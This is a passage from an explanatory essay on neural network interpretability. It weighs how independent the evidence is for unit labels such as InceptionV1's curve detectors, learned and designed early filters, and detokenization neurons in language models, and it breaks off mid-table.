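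Labeling errors can add up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that each first-layer label has a 95% chance of being right and each second-layer label depends on five of them. If errors are independent, all five are right 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For a third-layer label that depends on five such second-layer labels, the figure is 28% (0.95²⁵). This is too pessimistic because a description can still be right when one of its five labels is wrong, but also too optimistic because labels that come from the same habit of thought tend to be wrong together.

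### Feature visualizations as names for units

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain how researchers read the weights between hidden layers. They compare a trained network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its instructions. To follow the instructions, a person first has to name the variables. Voss and colleagues mostly use feature visualizations for this, which they describe as "automatic variable names".

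Some researchers study a unit by selecting the earlier units with the largest weights to it. They draw each connection as a small grid of positive and negative weights beside a visualization of the earlier unit. They can also combine all the weights at one grid position and visualize the result. For a unit they identify as a car detector, these pictures show windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones.

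The weights in such a diagram don't depend on feature visualization. They can establish that unit A excites unit B from the top of the grid and inhibits it from the bottom, but the conclusion that unit B responds to windows above wheels also requires the pictures to be right. If someone shuffled the pictures among the units, the explanation would change even though every weight stayed the same. So a circuit interpreted this way isn't fully independent confirmation of the visualizations used to interpret it.

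The weights can provide some support for a unit's supposed function. Voss and colleagues took the weights leading into six units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, and used a factorization to reduce them to two groups of inputs. They identify one group as high-frequency patterns and the other as low-frequency. The factorization used only weights, so if the pictures used to interpret the inputs had been wrong at random, there would have been no reason for them to fall into two sensible groups. But this agreement gives little protection against an error that all the pictures share, such as making every unit that responds to brightness gradients look like an edge detector.

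One way to depend less on the names of intermediate units is to skip those units. Voss and colleagues often multiply the weights of adjacent layers, ignoring the nonlinear functions between them, to get "expanded weights" that connect a unit directly to units two or more layers back. This works well for a unit that detects black and white at its center. Its five strongest inputs are units that separate black and white from colour, and the expanded weights show that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the middle of the patch.

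The method fails badly for the second-layer unit that computed |z|. Its expanded weights are w + (−w) = 0, which would suggest that it responds to nothing. The same thing happens with a unit in InceptionV1 that detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, regardless of which side is fine. Fine texture excites this unit in some contexts and inhibits it in others. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the unit looks unresponsive to fine texture.

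Voss and colleagues mention several remedies: calculating the strongest excitation that one unit can ever produce in another, examining how the units interact on a particular image, or looking for the main patterns of interaction across many images. All are sensible, but the last two again require choosing a dataset, and the first, like feature visualization, focuses on an extreme case. Verification with these remedies therefore combines several methods and no longer relies strictly on the weights.

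Another difficulty is that many small weights could add up to a large effect. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights because there are too many others to inspect, and they say they don't know how much the small ones matter. If a unit has five input weights of 1 and 250 of 0.02, and every input is equally active, the small weights together contribute as much as the large ones, so a diagram of the top five would omit half of the unit's weighted input.

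A stricter approach would treat the names only as hypotheses and try to build a working unit from them, as researchers did with a hand-built network of curve detectors.

### What surveys of learned filters found

Examining the weights of many filters together can also be informative. In some recent image networks, including the ConvNeXt family, each spatial filter reads a single channel, and a later step mixes the channels. Older networks combine these two operations. Each spatial filter in the newer networks is therefore one small grid of numbers, about as easy to read as the toy edge filter.

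Lindeberg and colleagues summarize studies from 2024 and 2025 that examined millions of these filters. An automatic clustering procedure sorted them into a few groups that resemble either a Gaussian (a smooth bump, which blurs the input) or a derivative of a Gaussian (a dark-to-bright transition with soft sides). The same shapes appeared at different depths, in different architectures and after training on different kinds of images. The researchers then replaced the filters in one ConvNeXt network with copies from a shrinking list of candidates. They could cut the list to eight, which they call the "master key filters", before accuracy dropped.

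This evidence has two advantages over a gallery of labelled units. It doesn't involve feature visualization or top-activating examples, and the researchers didn't pick out filters that looked interesting.

Lindeberg and colleagues also had an independent standard for what a derivative filter should look like. Scale-space theory is a branch of mathematics used to derive filters from general requirements on a vision system, such as how it should behave when the image changes size. For a first layer, the resulting filters are Gaussians and their derivatives. In a derivative filter, the spread of the weights, measured as variance, should be twice as large along the direction of the brightness change as across it. For the two master key filters that are centered on their patch, the measured ratios are about 2.1 and 2.0. Four others resemble differences between neighboring pixels, so their centers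 should be half a pixel to one side. The measured offsets run from about 0.56 to 0.69 pixels, and Lindeberg and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch.

So "derivative filter" is a well-supported description of some of these shapes. But when the researchers assigned each of the network's 6,624 spatial filters to the closest of the eight types, only 23% were derivatives, while 63% blurred their input and 14% sharpened it.

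The shape of a filter also doesn't show what quantity it is a derivative of. The network in the study begins with a separate layer that cuts the image into small patches, so none of the 6,624 filters takes pixels directly as input. A filter with the row (−1, 0, 1) computes the difference between right and left in whatever its input channel represents. That might be something close to brightness in an early layer, or evidence of fur in a late one. To find out, a researcher has to follow the chain of inference up from the pixels.

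### Replacing learned filters with designed ones

If early layers mostly detect edges and similar patterns, a network should work nearly as well when engineers design those layers by hand. Researchers have tried this for more than a decade, often with wavelets, which are short waves that fade out at both ends and look much like Gabor filters. An early attempt, *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013), found that two layers of fixed wavelets gave about the same accuracy on the Caltech image collections as two layers that had learned their filters from the much larger ImageNet collection.

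These fixed layers compute a scattering transform. For each of several sizes and orientations, the transform slides a wavelet ψ across the image x, takes the magnitude of the result, and averages it over a neighborhood with a blurring filter φ. In symbols, this is |x ⋆ ψ| ⋆ φ, where ⋆ means sliding a filter across an image. Averaging removes fine detail, so a second round recovers some of it by applying wavelets to |x ⋆ ψ| before averaging. People choose every number in this procedure in advance.

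In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) put a scattering transform in front of a modern network and concluded that early layers do not necessarily need to be learned. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018) extended this work in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*. They replaced early layers partly because they considered it complicated, and possibly intractable, to understand exactly what the learned ones do.

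Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, instead based their network, VOneNet, on neuroscience. It begins with fixed Gabor filters whose sizes, orientations and stripe widths follow measurements from the primary visual cortex of primates, the first cortical area that processes images. Random noise is added to the filters' output to imitate real neurons. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the spatial filters throughout a ConvNeXt network, not only in its early layers, with idealized versions of the eight master key filters.

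| Source | Designed part | Test | Accuracy with designed filters | Accuracy of learned comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oyallon and colleagues (2018) | Scattering, then a shallow network | ImageNet | 57.0% | 56.9% (AlexNet) |
| Oyallon and colleagues (2018) | Scattering, then a 10-layer ResNet | ImageNet | 68.7% | 68.9% (ResNet-18) |
| Oyallon and colleagues (2018) | Scattering, then a wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 96.0% (larger wide ResNet) |
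| Dapello and colleagues (2020) | Gabor filters with noise | ImageNet | 71.7% | 75.6% (ResNet50) |
| Lindeberg and colleagues (2025) | Eight idealized filter types | ImageNet | 82.5% | 82.8% (ConvNeXt V2 Tiny) |

The ImageNet results are impressive. VOneNet's gap is mostly due to the noise, since removing the noise raised accuracy by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the designed version made about 70% more errors than the best learned network, although the two also differ in other ways. *Efficient Hybrid Network* reviewed later designs and still described a significant performance gap between hybrid and fully trained networks as of 2022.

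Designed filters also make the next layer easier to interpret. In a scattering network, researchers know the size and orientation that each channel represents because they chose them. Oyallon and colleagues could therefore interpret the first learned layer above the transform without visualizing anything. They found that it mostly combined orientations so that its output changes little when part of the image rotates. To check this, they rewrote the layer's weights in terms of how quickly they vary with orientation and set the smallest 80% of the resulting coefficients to zero. Without retraining, accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

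A successful replacement shows only that the designed filters are sufficient, so learned early layers may still be doing something different from the wavelets. In every row of the table, the researchers trained other parts of the network with the designed filters in place, so those parts could adapt to them. A network might do equally well with several quite different kinds of early layers.

VOneNet is a good example because its filters are not copies of learned ones. Dapello and colleagues describe them as considerably more varied than the first-layer filters of standard networks. When an attacker makes tiny changes to the images to cause mistakes, VOneNet's accuracy is 51.1%, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary ResNet50. Most of this difference depends on the noise, but without it the network still scores about 20.5%. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End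 Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes a successor that also simulates earlier stages of vision. It was 18.5% more robust than a standard network in relative terms, again with a small loss of accuracy on clean images.

Two networks with similar accuracy can still disagree on many images. The scattering network with 68.7% accuracy is wrong on 31.3% of images, and ResNet-18 is wrong on 31.1%. If they never made a mistake on the same image, one would be right and the other wrong on 62.4% of images. The real figure is surely much lower, but 62.4% is consistent with both accuracy scores.

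A front end's general design also doesn't determine how later layers use it. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compares two variants of a front end modeled on visual cortex and finds that the groups of units with the greatest effect on later layers differ between them. A label such as "Gabor filter" could be correct for a unit in either variant and still be a poor guide to how later layers use that unit.

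Replacing filters without retraining is a much better test of whether the designed filters do the same job as the learned ones, because the rest of the network can't adapt. Lindeberg and colleagues also ran this test on a trained ConvNeXt network, replacing each spatial filter with the closest of their eight idealized types and adjusting only its strength and baseline. Accuracy was 65.7%, about 17 points below the original network's. When they instead froze the idealized filters and trained the other weights, accuracy fell by only 0.25 points.

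The 17-point drop is hard to interpret on its own because it came from replacing all 18 layers of spatial filters at once. If replacing each layer removed the same proportion of the remaining accuracy, the loss per layer would be only about 1.3%. The idealized filters may therefore describe each layer closely and still miss details that the trained network relies on. Researchers could test this by replacing the filters of one layer at a time, without retraining, and comparing the modified network's outputs with the original's image by image.

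## How independent is the evidence for curve detectors?

Beyond the first layers, researchers mostly have to establish a unit's function by experiment. They have probably done this most thoroughly for the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues describe them as firing on curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. In 2020 the same team, then at OpenAI, examined the ten units closely, which took months instead of the week it had expected.

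The team made four claims about the units:

- Curves themselves make them fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves in photographs.
- They fire on curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- They have no meaningful second function.
- Together they cover every orientation.

All four are response claims, but some are harder to support than others. One good experiment can show that curves make a unit fire, but the claim that the unit has no second function covers every input that isn't a curve.

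### Pictures and photographs

The team ran feature visualization on the units many times and always got curves, even with a diversity term that rewards the search for producing varied pictures. This is a sensible way to look for a second function, because a unit that responded equally to cats and cars should yield pictures of both.

Feature visualization has an advantage over photographs here. Many of the photographs that most activate unit 379, the unit the team studied in most detail, contain clocks, so photographs alone can't easily show whether it detects curves or clocks. Olah and colleagues argue that everything in a feature visualization is there because it raised the activation, and the search for an image that activates unit 379 produced curves without clocks.

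However, every run of the search optimizes for strong activation, with or without a diversity term. Geirhos and colleagues note that visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Their manipulation of ResNet-50 relied on this gap: they added a component that stayed inactive at the activation levels photographs reach and determined the visualization at higher levels. Ordinary networks have the same gap, so a visualization is evidence about a unit's behavior at activation levels that photographs seldom reach.

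The team recognized this problem and sampled photographs at random from all levels of activation. At the strongest levels, the photographs contained curves like the one in the visualization. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat, at the wrong angle or otherwise imperfect. When activations were measured before the nonlinear function, most photographs with values near zero had straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

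This is much better evidence than a list of top-activating examples. We would not expect a unit that responded to any busy, high-contrast patch to be inhibited by a curve that faces the wrong way. But the photographs all came from ImageNet, and the people looking at them already had expectations about what they would find.

### Blind labels and the picture that overruled them

To reduce the influence of that expectation, Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each one activated unit 379. The team had drawn a fixed number of photographs from each band of activation.

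The labels weren't completely independent of feature visualization, because the team used the unit's visualization to define the categories. A "curve" had to have a similar orientation to the one in the visualization, and an "opposing curve" had to differ from it by more than 45 degrees. This dependence is fairly harmless, because the visualization supplied an angle but Cammarata still had to decide whether each photograph contained an arc. If the angle had been wrong, the labels would not have tracked the activations.

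The labels tracked the activations well when unit 379 fired strongly. But the unit fires in only 11% of cases, and activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. When the team weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs in ImageNet, most of the images labelled as curves were ones where the unit fired weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves. For the same reason, it did not publish a precision-recall curve, which would have shown what share of firings were curves and what share of curves caused firing.

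The paper instead used a measure that gives strong activations more weight. If p(a) is the frequency of activation a, the unit's expected activation is the sum of a·p(a) over all positive levels. If c(a) is the share of photographs at that level with a given label, that label contributes the sum of a·p(a)·c(a). Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's expected activation.

Weighting firings by strength makes sense because later layers multiply activations by weights and add them up. The weighting also changes the result a lot. If strengths follow an exponential distribution, the strongest 19% of firings contribute half of the total. But the team adopted this measure after a simple count had looked unfavorable, and 45% of the weighted total still came from photographs labelled as unrelated or opposing. If those labels are right, "curve detector" describes only a little more than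 half of the unit's output.

The team argued that many of the labels were wrong. For each photograph, it multiplied the activations in the previous layer, mixed3a, by their weights into unit 379 to get each earlier unit's contribution. It then used feature visualization to synthesize a picture that would activate the main contributors. For many photographs labelled as containing no curve, the synthesized pictures contained subtle curves.

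Cammarata had reported difficulty with such cases. After looking at curves for a long time, he began to see afterimages and found it hard to tell whether a faint curve was an illusion. The team used a visualization to overrule the blind labels, concluding that he had missed real curves and that the unit was a "superhuman curve detector" on these images.

Fatigue is a believable explanation, but the attribution visualization is a poor test of it. The arithmetic is fairly sound because the weights do determine which earlier units contributed, although Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their multiplied-out weights ignore one nonlinear step between the two layers. But the team pictured those contributions using feature visualization, which draws what the earlier units respond to most strongly. That may differ from what made them fire on this photograph.

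Unit 379 gets most of its input from earlier curve and line detectors. If one of those curve detectors fires on a patch of fur, the attribution visualization will show a small curve there, because that detector's own visualization looks like a curve. We should therefore expect attribution visualizations to show curves almost whenever unit 379 fires, whether or not the photograph contains one.

If a smooth ramp activates the toy edge filter, and the filter makes a later unit fire, the arithmetic correctly credits the filter. But the filter's visualization can be a sharp boundary between black and white. Someone who sees it could conclude that the original image contains a "subtle edge" and that a person who labelled the image "no edge" was wrong.

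The correction also rechecked only the photographs where the unit fired and the label was negative. Afterimages can make people see curves that aren't there as well as miss ones that are, so some photographs labelled as curves may have contained none, and this recheck can't find those mistakes. Rechecking only disagreements can also raise agreement without adding any information about curves. Suppose labels and activations agree on 60 of 100 photographs, and a second judge settles the other 40 by tossing a coin. Agreement rises to about 80.

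A second round of blind labelling would have settled most of this. The team could have mixed the photographs that activated the unit despite negative labels with an equal number of negatively labelled photographs that did not. Several rested people could then have looked for faint curves in short sessions, without seeing activations or attribution visualizations. If they found curves in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, the reinterpretation would be convincing. If they found curves in 30% of both, faint curves would just be common in photographs. The team could also have erased each supposed curve and, as a control, a patch of the same size elsewhere, then compared the drops in activation.

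The subtle curves may well be real in many of these photographs. But the team cites this labelling and the attribution visualizations as its evidence that any second function must be rare, and the visualizations can't support that claim.

### Rotating photographs and drawing curves

The next experiments required less judgment. The team took photographs that activated one curve detector, rotated them step by step, and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each unit's response rose and fell smoothly around its preferred orientation, and as one unit stopped firing, the next started.

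Olah and colleagues borrowed these graphs, called tuning curves, from visual neuroscience. The angle of rotation is known exactly and doesn't depend on the network, but the choice of photographs does, because the team selected ones that already activated a unit. The experiment is good evidence that the units are rotated versions of the same detector, but much weaker evidence about what they detect. A filter that detects brightness slope also produces a smooth bump. When a smooth brightness ramp rotates by an angle θ, the toy filter's response is multiplied by cos θ, so it falls to 71% at 45 degrees and zero at 90.

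To test for curves in particular, the team used a program to draw arcs with chosen radii and orientations, then ran the images through the network. This is input-level verification, which means measuring a unit's response to inputs whose relevant property is defined without reference to the network. Nobody has to recognize a curve in a photograph, so neither fatigue nor a misleading visualization can affect the result.

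Some drawn curves activated units up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and the curves that produced the strongest responses had an orientation and curvature similar to those in the feature visualization. At most about 0.17% of any set of numbers can lie that far above the mean, so these plain drawings activated the units more than almost every photograph did. The drawings contained no clocks or fur, and changing the colour of the curve or filling in the shape made little difference. This is about as strong as evidence gets that curves themselves make these units fire.

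A unit that responds to curves might respond to any shape with a suitable orientation, so the team also tested angles, each made of two straight arms. Responses were higher when one arm lined up with a tangent of the unit's preferred curve, and highest when both did, at the angle that most resembled the curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages, and the highest response increased at every stage.

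This experiment could have shown that "curve detector" was the wrong name, if sharp corners had activated the units as strongly as arcs. The result supports the name, but as a matter of degree, because the units also respond partially to angles and to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. Some response to straight edges isn't surprising, since a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius.

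The drawings also showed that very small changes in orientation or curvature, hardly visible to a person, could move the response by several standard deviations. The team took this as a sign that the units are fragile, and saw the same thing in Gabor-like units as early as the second layer. When it plotted responses by angle, it found two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom, although Olah and colleagues had written that the detectors tile the full 360 degrees. The team pointed to "double curve" units, which respond to two orientations and help to fill the gaps. Gorton later searched for the missing detectors with a sparse autoencoder.

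One strength of drawn stimuli is that they could produce results that contradicted the team's own claims. They exposed the gaps and the fragility, which the team's other methods had missed. Other researchers can also repeat the test if they have the same network. Gorton compared a PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 with the original and found small differences in one normalization step that significantly changed the model's behavior.

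Input-level verification is limited because it can't test every possible input. A drawing program can vary only the properties someone has thought of, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of properties. Twenty values each for orientation and curvature make 400 drawings, but twenty values for each of ten properties would make about 10 trillion. The team chose orientation and curvature based on photographs, and it tested angles because it couldn't draw every possible shape.

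A polysemantic unit shows how serious this problem can be. Olah and colleagues describe a unit deeper in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Someone who thought it was a cat-face detector could draw thousands of cats from every angle, confirm the response each time, and never discover that it also responds to cars. The drawings would establish, entirely independently of other interpretability methods, that cat faces activate the unit, but the label "cat-face detector" would still be incomplete.

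Something similar happened with a unit in the layer after mixed3b, which looked like a detector of upward-facing curves but had a puzzling secondary response at two other angles. Photographs showed that the unit was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from above. The team decided it was better to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and acknowledged that such choices are partly subjective.

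Feature visualization can suggest shapes that nobody would think to draw. In visualizations of the curve detectors, small lines stick out at right angles to the curve, a pattern the team called combing. The team considered several explanations, including wheel spokes and clock markings, fur, and a by-product of how the network builds the detectors, but did not settle on one. The visualizations suggest that these lines may affect the detectors' response, which researchers can check by drawing curves with and without them.

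*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the drawn-curve test to a newer type of image network, which divides an image into patches. For each feature already identified as a curve detector, the paper records the highest activation across all patches, then the highest across all images whose curves share an angle. This gives a clear graph of preferred orientation. But because the graph uses the maximum over all curvatures, a feature that fires on only one curvature gets the same graph as one that fires on all of them.

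### A curve detector built by hand

Another way to test an explanation is to build something from it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built an artificial network meant to detect curves by the same algorithm as InceptionV1. Instead of training it, they set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers with a small Python program, which Olah (2020) describes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*.

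The design starts with Gabor filters, combines them into short line segments, then into longer lines and small curves, and then into full curve detectors. At each step, a unit gets positive weights from earlier units that line up with the tangents of its own shape. The network has around 50,000 parameters, but most units are rotated copies of others, so a person has about 50 times less to understand.

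The team compared how the artificial and natural units respond to drawn curves. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial units "approximate" the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial units are less robust to changes in colour and texture, which suggests that the trained network does more than the algorithm the team described.

As with the designed filters, a match proves only that the algorithm is sufficient to produce units that respond to curves. Until someone built the artificial network, the explanation that "curves come from lines that follow a tangent" could have been missing something essential. The comparison used drawn curves, so it also doesn't rely on visualizations.

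A match on drawn curves may also not extend to other images. The toy edge filter and its altered version, with 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the right column, give identical responses to every image in which each column has a single brightness. A researcher who tested them only on such images would find a perfect match, even though the two filters respond very differently to other images. Two networks can likewise respond the same way to clean arcs but differently to photographs.

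Olah and colleagues call the construction a "cleanroom" reimplementation. In software, this usually means that the people who write the new program haven't read the old one. That separation was missing here, since *Curve Circuits* credits Olah with both the artificial network and the earliest understanding of how the curve detectors are built. This isn't a problem if the aim is to test whether Olah understood the detectors, but the match would be weaker evidence of that if Olah had kept adjusting the weights until the graphs looked alike.

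Correlation over ordinary photographs would be a stricter measure of the match. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used it to evaluate circuits they had simplified by removing connections from a trained network. They compared a unit's activations before and after the removal on 2,000 ImageNet images. For one unit in the third layer of AlexNet, they reduced 12,864 small filters to 13 and still got highly correlated activations. Starting from trained weights made this easier than building a network from nothing, but the same measure would work for a handmade unit. An even harder test is to put the handmade units into the trained network without retraining it, as Lindeberg and colleagues did with their idealized filters.

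### Sorting the seven arguments

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for their label, including the drawn curves and the handmade network. The table lists all seven, starting with those that depend least on other interpretability methods.

| Argument | What it gets independently | What it borrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic examples | Radius and orientation, from the drawing program | The hypothesis and the choice of shapes |
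| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by a person, compared on drawn curves | A design learned from studying the trained network |
| Joint tuning | The exact angle of rotation | Photographs chosen by the units' own activations |
| Dataset examples | Responses to real photographs | ImageNet's selection of images and a person's judgment |
| Feature implementation | The weights into the unit | Names for earlier units |
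| Feature use | The weights out of the unit | Names for later units |
| Feature visualization | Freedom from any dataset | Its own role in suggesting the label |

Feature visualization ranks last for independence because it helped produce the label, but it could still be more accurate than some methods ranked above it.

The two arguments from the trained weights are harder to classify as independent or not. The strong positive weights between an early curve detector and a mixed3b detector with the same orientation form an arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation. A unit that had nothing to do with curves would have this pattern only by a remarkable coincidence.

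But the argument from the weights depends on knowing which earlier units are curve detectors and how each is oriented, so any errors in the visualizations used to identify them carry over into the argument. In this case there is a simple remedy: researchers could use drawn curves instead of visualizations to measure the orientation of each early curve detector, and then check whether the weights form the predicted arc.

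Even then, the weights wouldn't exclude a second function. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of another cause of firing, but they mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. A weight's size is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 randomly chosen units in each of several networks. Circuits selected by weight size alone preserved the units' activations less well than circuits selected by measures that also include the effect on the unit.

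As evidence of how the network uses curve detectors, the team points to later units that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This argument depends on the names of those later units, and a unit's name can be a poor guide to its use. For example, the team found that later layers often seem to use units it had identified as triangle detectors simply as detectors of several edges. Editing the network is a more direct test. Olah reports that removing a detector of right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right.

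### How the neighboring units got their labels

The ten curve detectors are less than 1% of the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The team surveyed all 1,056 units in 2020 and sorted them into families such as Gabor filters, colour contrast, lines, curves and fur. Olah estimated that the team understood about 80% of early vision quite well, compared with about 30% of the roughly 10,000 units in the whole network.

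To name a unit, the team looked at its feature visualization, at photographs that activated it, and at its connections to the layers before and after. The team wrote entire articles about a few units but spent only a few minutes on many others. It was open about this, and described many of its families as categories of convenience or ones in which it had little confidence. Someone who takes a label from this survey as ground truth may therefore be relying on a brief look at images.

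*Network Dissection* (2017) offered a partial, automatic check. It defines interpretability as alignment between units and a set of concepts that people understand. The concepts come from Broden, a large collection of images with labeled regions. According to MIT CSAIL's *Network Dissection* page, the method compares each unit's response with these concepts and assigns the unit the one that matches best. Because Broden's labels exist independently of the network, this resembles input-level verification with photographs instead of drawings.

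The two sets of labels often disagreed in mixed3b. Many units that looked to the team like detectors of curves, eyes or boundaries had only weak matches in Network Dissection, often with objects that seemed too complicated for such an early layer. For example, the best match for unit 372 was "cat", but the team concluded from looking at the unit that it detected whiskers pointing left.

In these cases the team trusted its own reading and had decent reasons to. A method with a fixed list of concepts has to return one from that list, even if the right one isn't there. Cats have whiskers, so a whisker detector would correlate with cats. A weak match is also weak evidence for any label.

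Still, both the team's reading and the unit's match with "cat" came largely from photographs. The argument that an early layer is unlikely to detect cats is reasonable, but it assumes something about what early layers do, which a survey of early layers is supposed to find out. The team could have used drawings to decide between the two labels. If unit 372 detects whiskers, it should fire for thin lines that fan out to the left, even without a cat, and should not fire for a cat with its whiskers erased.

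### Does agreement leave little to miss?

The team's case ultimately rests on the number of methods. It argued that researchers are unlikely to be missing something big if every perspective on a unit supports the same conclusion. The earlier calculations on agreement show how much this argument depends on the methods making separate mistakes. For the curve detectors, feature visualization contributes to the pictures, the definitions of the hand labels, the names in the circuit diagrams and the attribution visualizations, so a misleading tendency in that method could affect all four.

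The perspectives also didn't fully agree. The blind labels left 45% of unit 379's weighted activation unexplained, and the drawn curves showed gaps where the label predicted full coverage. The team resolved the disagreement over the labels by deciding that one perspective was wrong.

If unit 379 has a second function, it probably involves moderate activations, since otherwise feature visualization would have found it. If that function were common, the labelled photographs would have included examples of it, because the chance that more than 800 random draws all miss something that makes up 1% of the pool is only about 0.03% (0.99⁸⁰⁰).

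But Cammarata would have labelled those photographs "unrelated", and the attribution visualizations would then have turned many of them into subtle curves. The team was well protected against failing to collect the evidence, but much less against explaining it away. The other experiments can't fill this gap, because the drawn curves don't test responses to fur or text, and the small weights remain unexplained. Olah and colleagues conclude only that other stimuli that fire these units must be rare or cause weaker activations. The second possibility leaves more room for other stimuli than it seems to, because most of the unit's activations are weak.

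The team also made the broader claim that it had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that a visualization and some photographs together are strong evidence about a unit. The first glance does seem to have been broadly right for these units. But the ten detectors are rotated versions of one another, so they count as close to a single success. One success is only 1.6 times as likely if first glances are right 80% of the time as it is if they are right half the time. This is little support for the labels of the many units that the team examined for a few minutes each.

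## How were detokenization neurons identified?

The best-known early units in language models are detokenization neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that many early neurons turn tokens into something more like words. Later researchers tested this idea in several ways.

### Where the label came from

Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in understanding the early neurons of ordinary transformers, so they trained new models with a different activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by a fraction that grows as the value increases relative to the others in the layer. If one neuron has a value of 4 and three others have 0, the 4 passes through almost unchanged. If all four have a value of 1, each falls to 0.25. Training therefore favors features represented by a single neuron.

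To test whether the new function made more neurons interpretable, some of the team read about 20 snippets of text for each neuron, all of which made it fire strongly. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and counted it as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, the new function raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%.

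The claim about early layers came from a more open-ended exploration of SoLU models with 16 to 64 layers. One early neuron fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending", which the tokenizer splits into "Trend" and "ing". Three others fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Elhage and colleagues say these investigations generally went only a bit deeper than the quick judgments, and that they aren't highly confident in most of their interpretations.

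The label therefore began as a hypothesis about strong activations in models designed to have cleaner neurons. In the quick test, the evaluators saw few examples of text that contained the supposed pattern but did not activate the neuron, so they could easily have missed that a neuron responded to only some instances of the pattern. They also differed in how much they tolerated weak, unrelated activations. The evaluator who seemed strictest found about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, compared with about 40% for the other two. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure because it covers only strong activations.

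SoLU may also have made the neurons seem more selective than they were. The team added a normalization step after SoLU to recover lost performance, and this step can scale suppressed values back up. One team member sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalization than before it. The sorting wasn't blind, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an artifact. Someone who looks only at activations before the normalization would miss much of what the later layers receive.

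Elhage and colleagues had a better check for single-layer models. A neuron in such a model affects the output only by raising or lowering the probability of each possible next token, and they could read these effects from the weights. For example, a neuron that fired on base64 text (data encoded as random-looking letters and digits) also raised the probability of more such text. The effects of an early neuron in a 64-layer model can't be read this directly, because dozens of later layers can change them.

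### Twenty-one phrases and their near misses

Gurnee and colleagues looked for detokenization neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are classifiers that predict a label from the activations of at most k neurons. With k = 1, they could find the single neuron whose activation best predicts the label.

The researchers started with the thousand most common word pairs in a test set from The Pile. They dropped pairs in which one word made the other too predictable, then selected by hand those that mean something quite different from their separate words. This left 21 phrases, including "prime factors", "living room" and "social security". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 snippets of 24 tokens that ended with it. They added 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second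 word preceded by a different word. The probe used only the activations at the last token.

For every phrase, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated these snippets almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

Part of this gap arises because the phrase is much more common in the test data than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires on all 2,000 snippets with the phrase and on 1% of the 8,000 without it. Then 2,000 of its 2,080 firings (96%) are correct. If the phrase occurs 10 times in a million tokens of ordinary text, and the neuron still fires on 1% of everything else, only about 10 of its 10,010 firings (0.1%) are correct. Gurnee and colleagues describe a real example, a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. It scored above 0.95 out of 1 on their test, but less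 than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

The near misses also left out most of the phrases that a neuron might respond to. One example is 70M.L1.N111, which is neuron 111 in layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) of the 70-million-parameter model. It fires on "prime factors", but also on "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and many other sequences.

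Someone who saw only the neuron's top-activating examples would have missed most of this variety and would probably have named the neuron after a German word. Gurnee and colleagues first ran the neuron on 300 million tokens from The Pile's test set. When they used 10 billion tokens from the training set instead, 16 of the top 20 examples were the token "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty).

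The apparent meaning of the BERT neurons changed between different kinds of text. Here both samples came from the same collection, and the larger one was still misleading. A larger sample makes the top examples more extreme. The top 20 of 10 billion tokens are one in every 500 million, so they provide almost no information about the neuron's ordinary behavior.

### How several unreliable neurons can identify one phrase

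Three neurons that each respond to "social security" can identify it together if they otherwise respond to different things. In this invented example, each neuron fires more strongly on some other phrase:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
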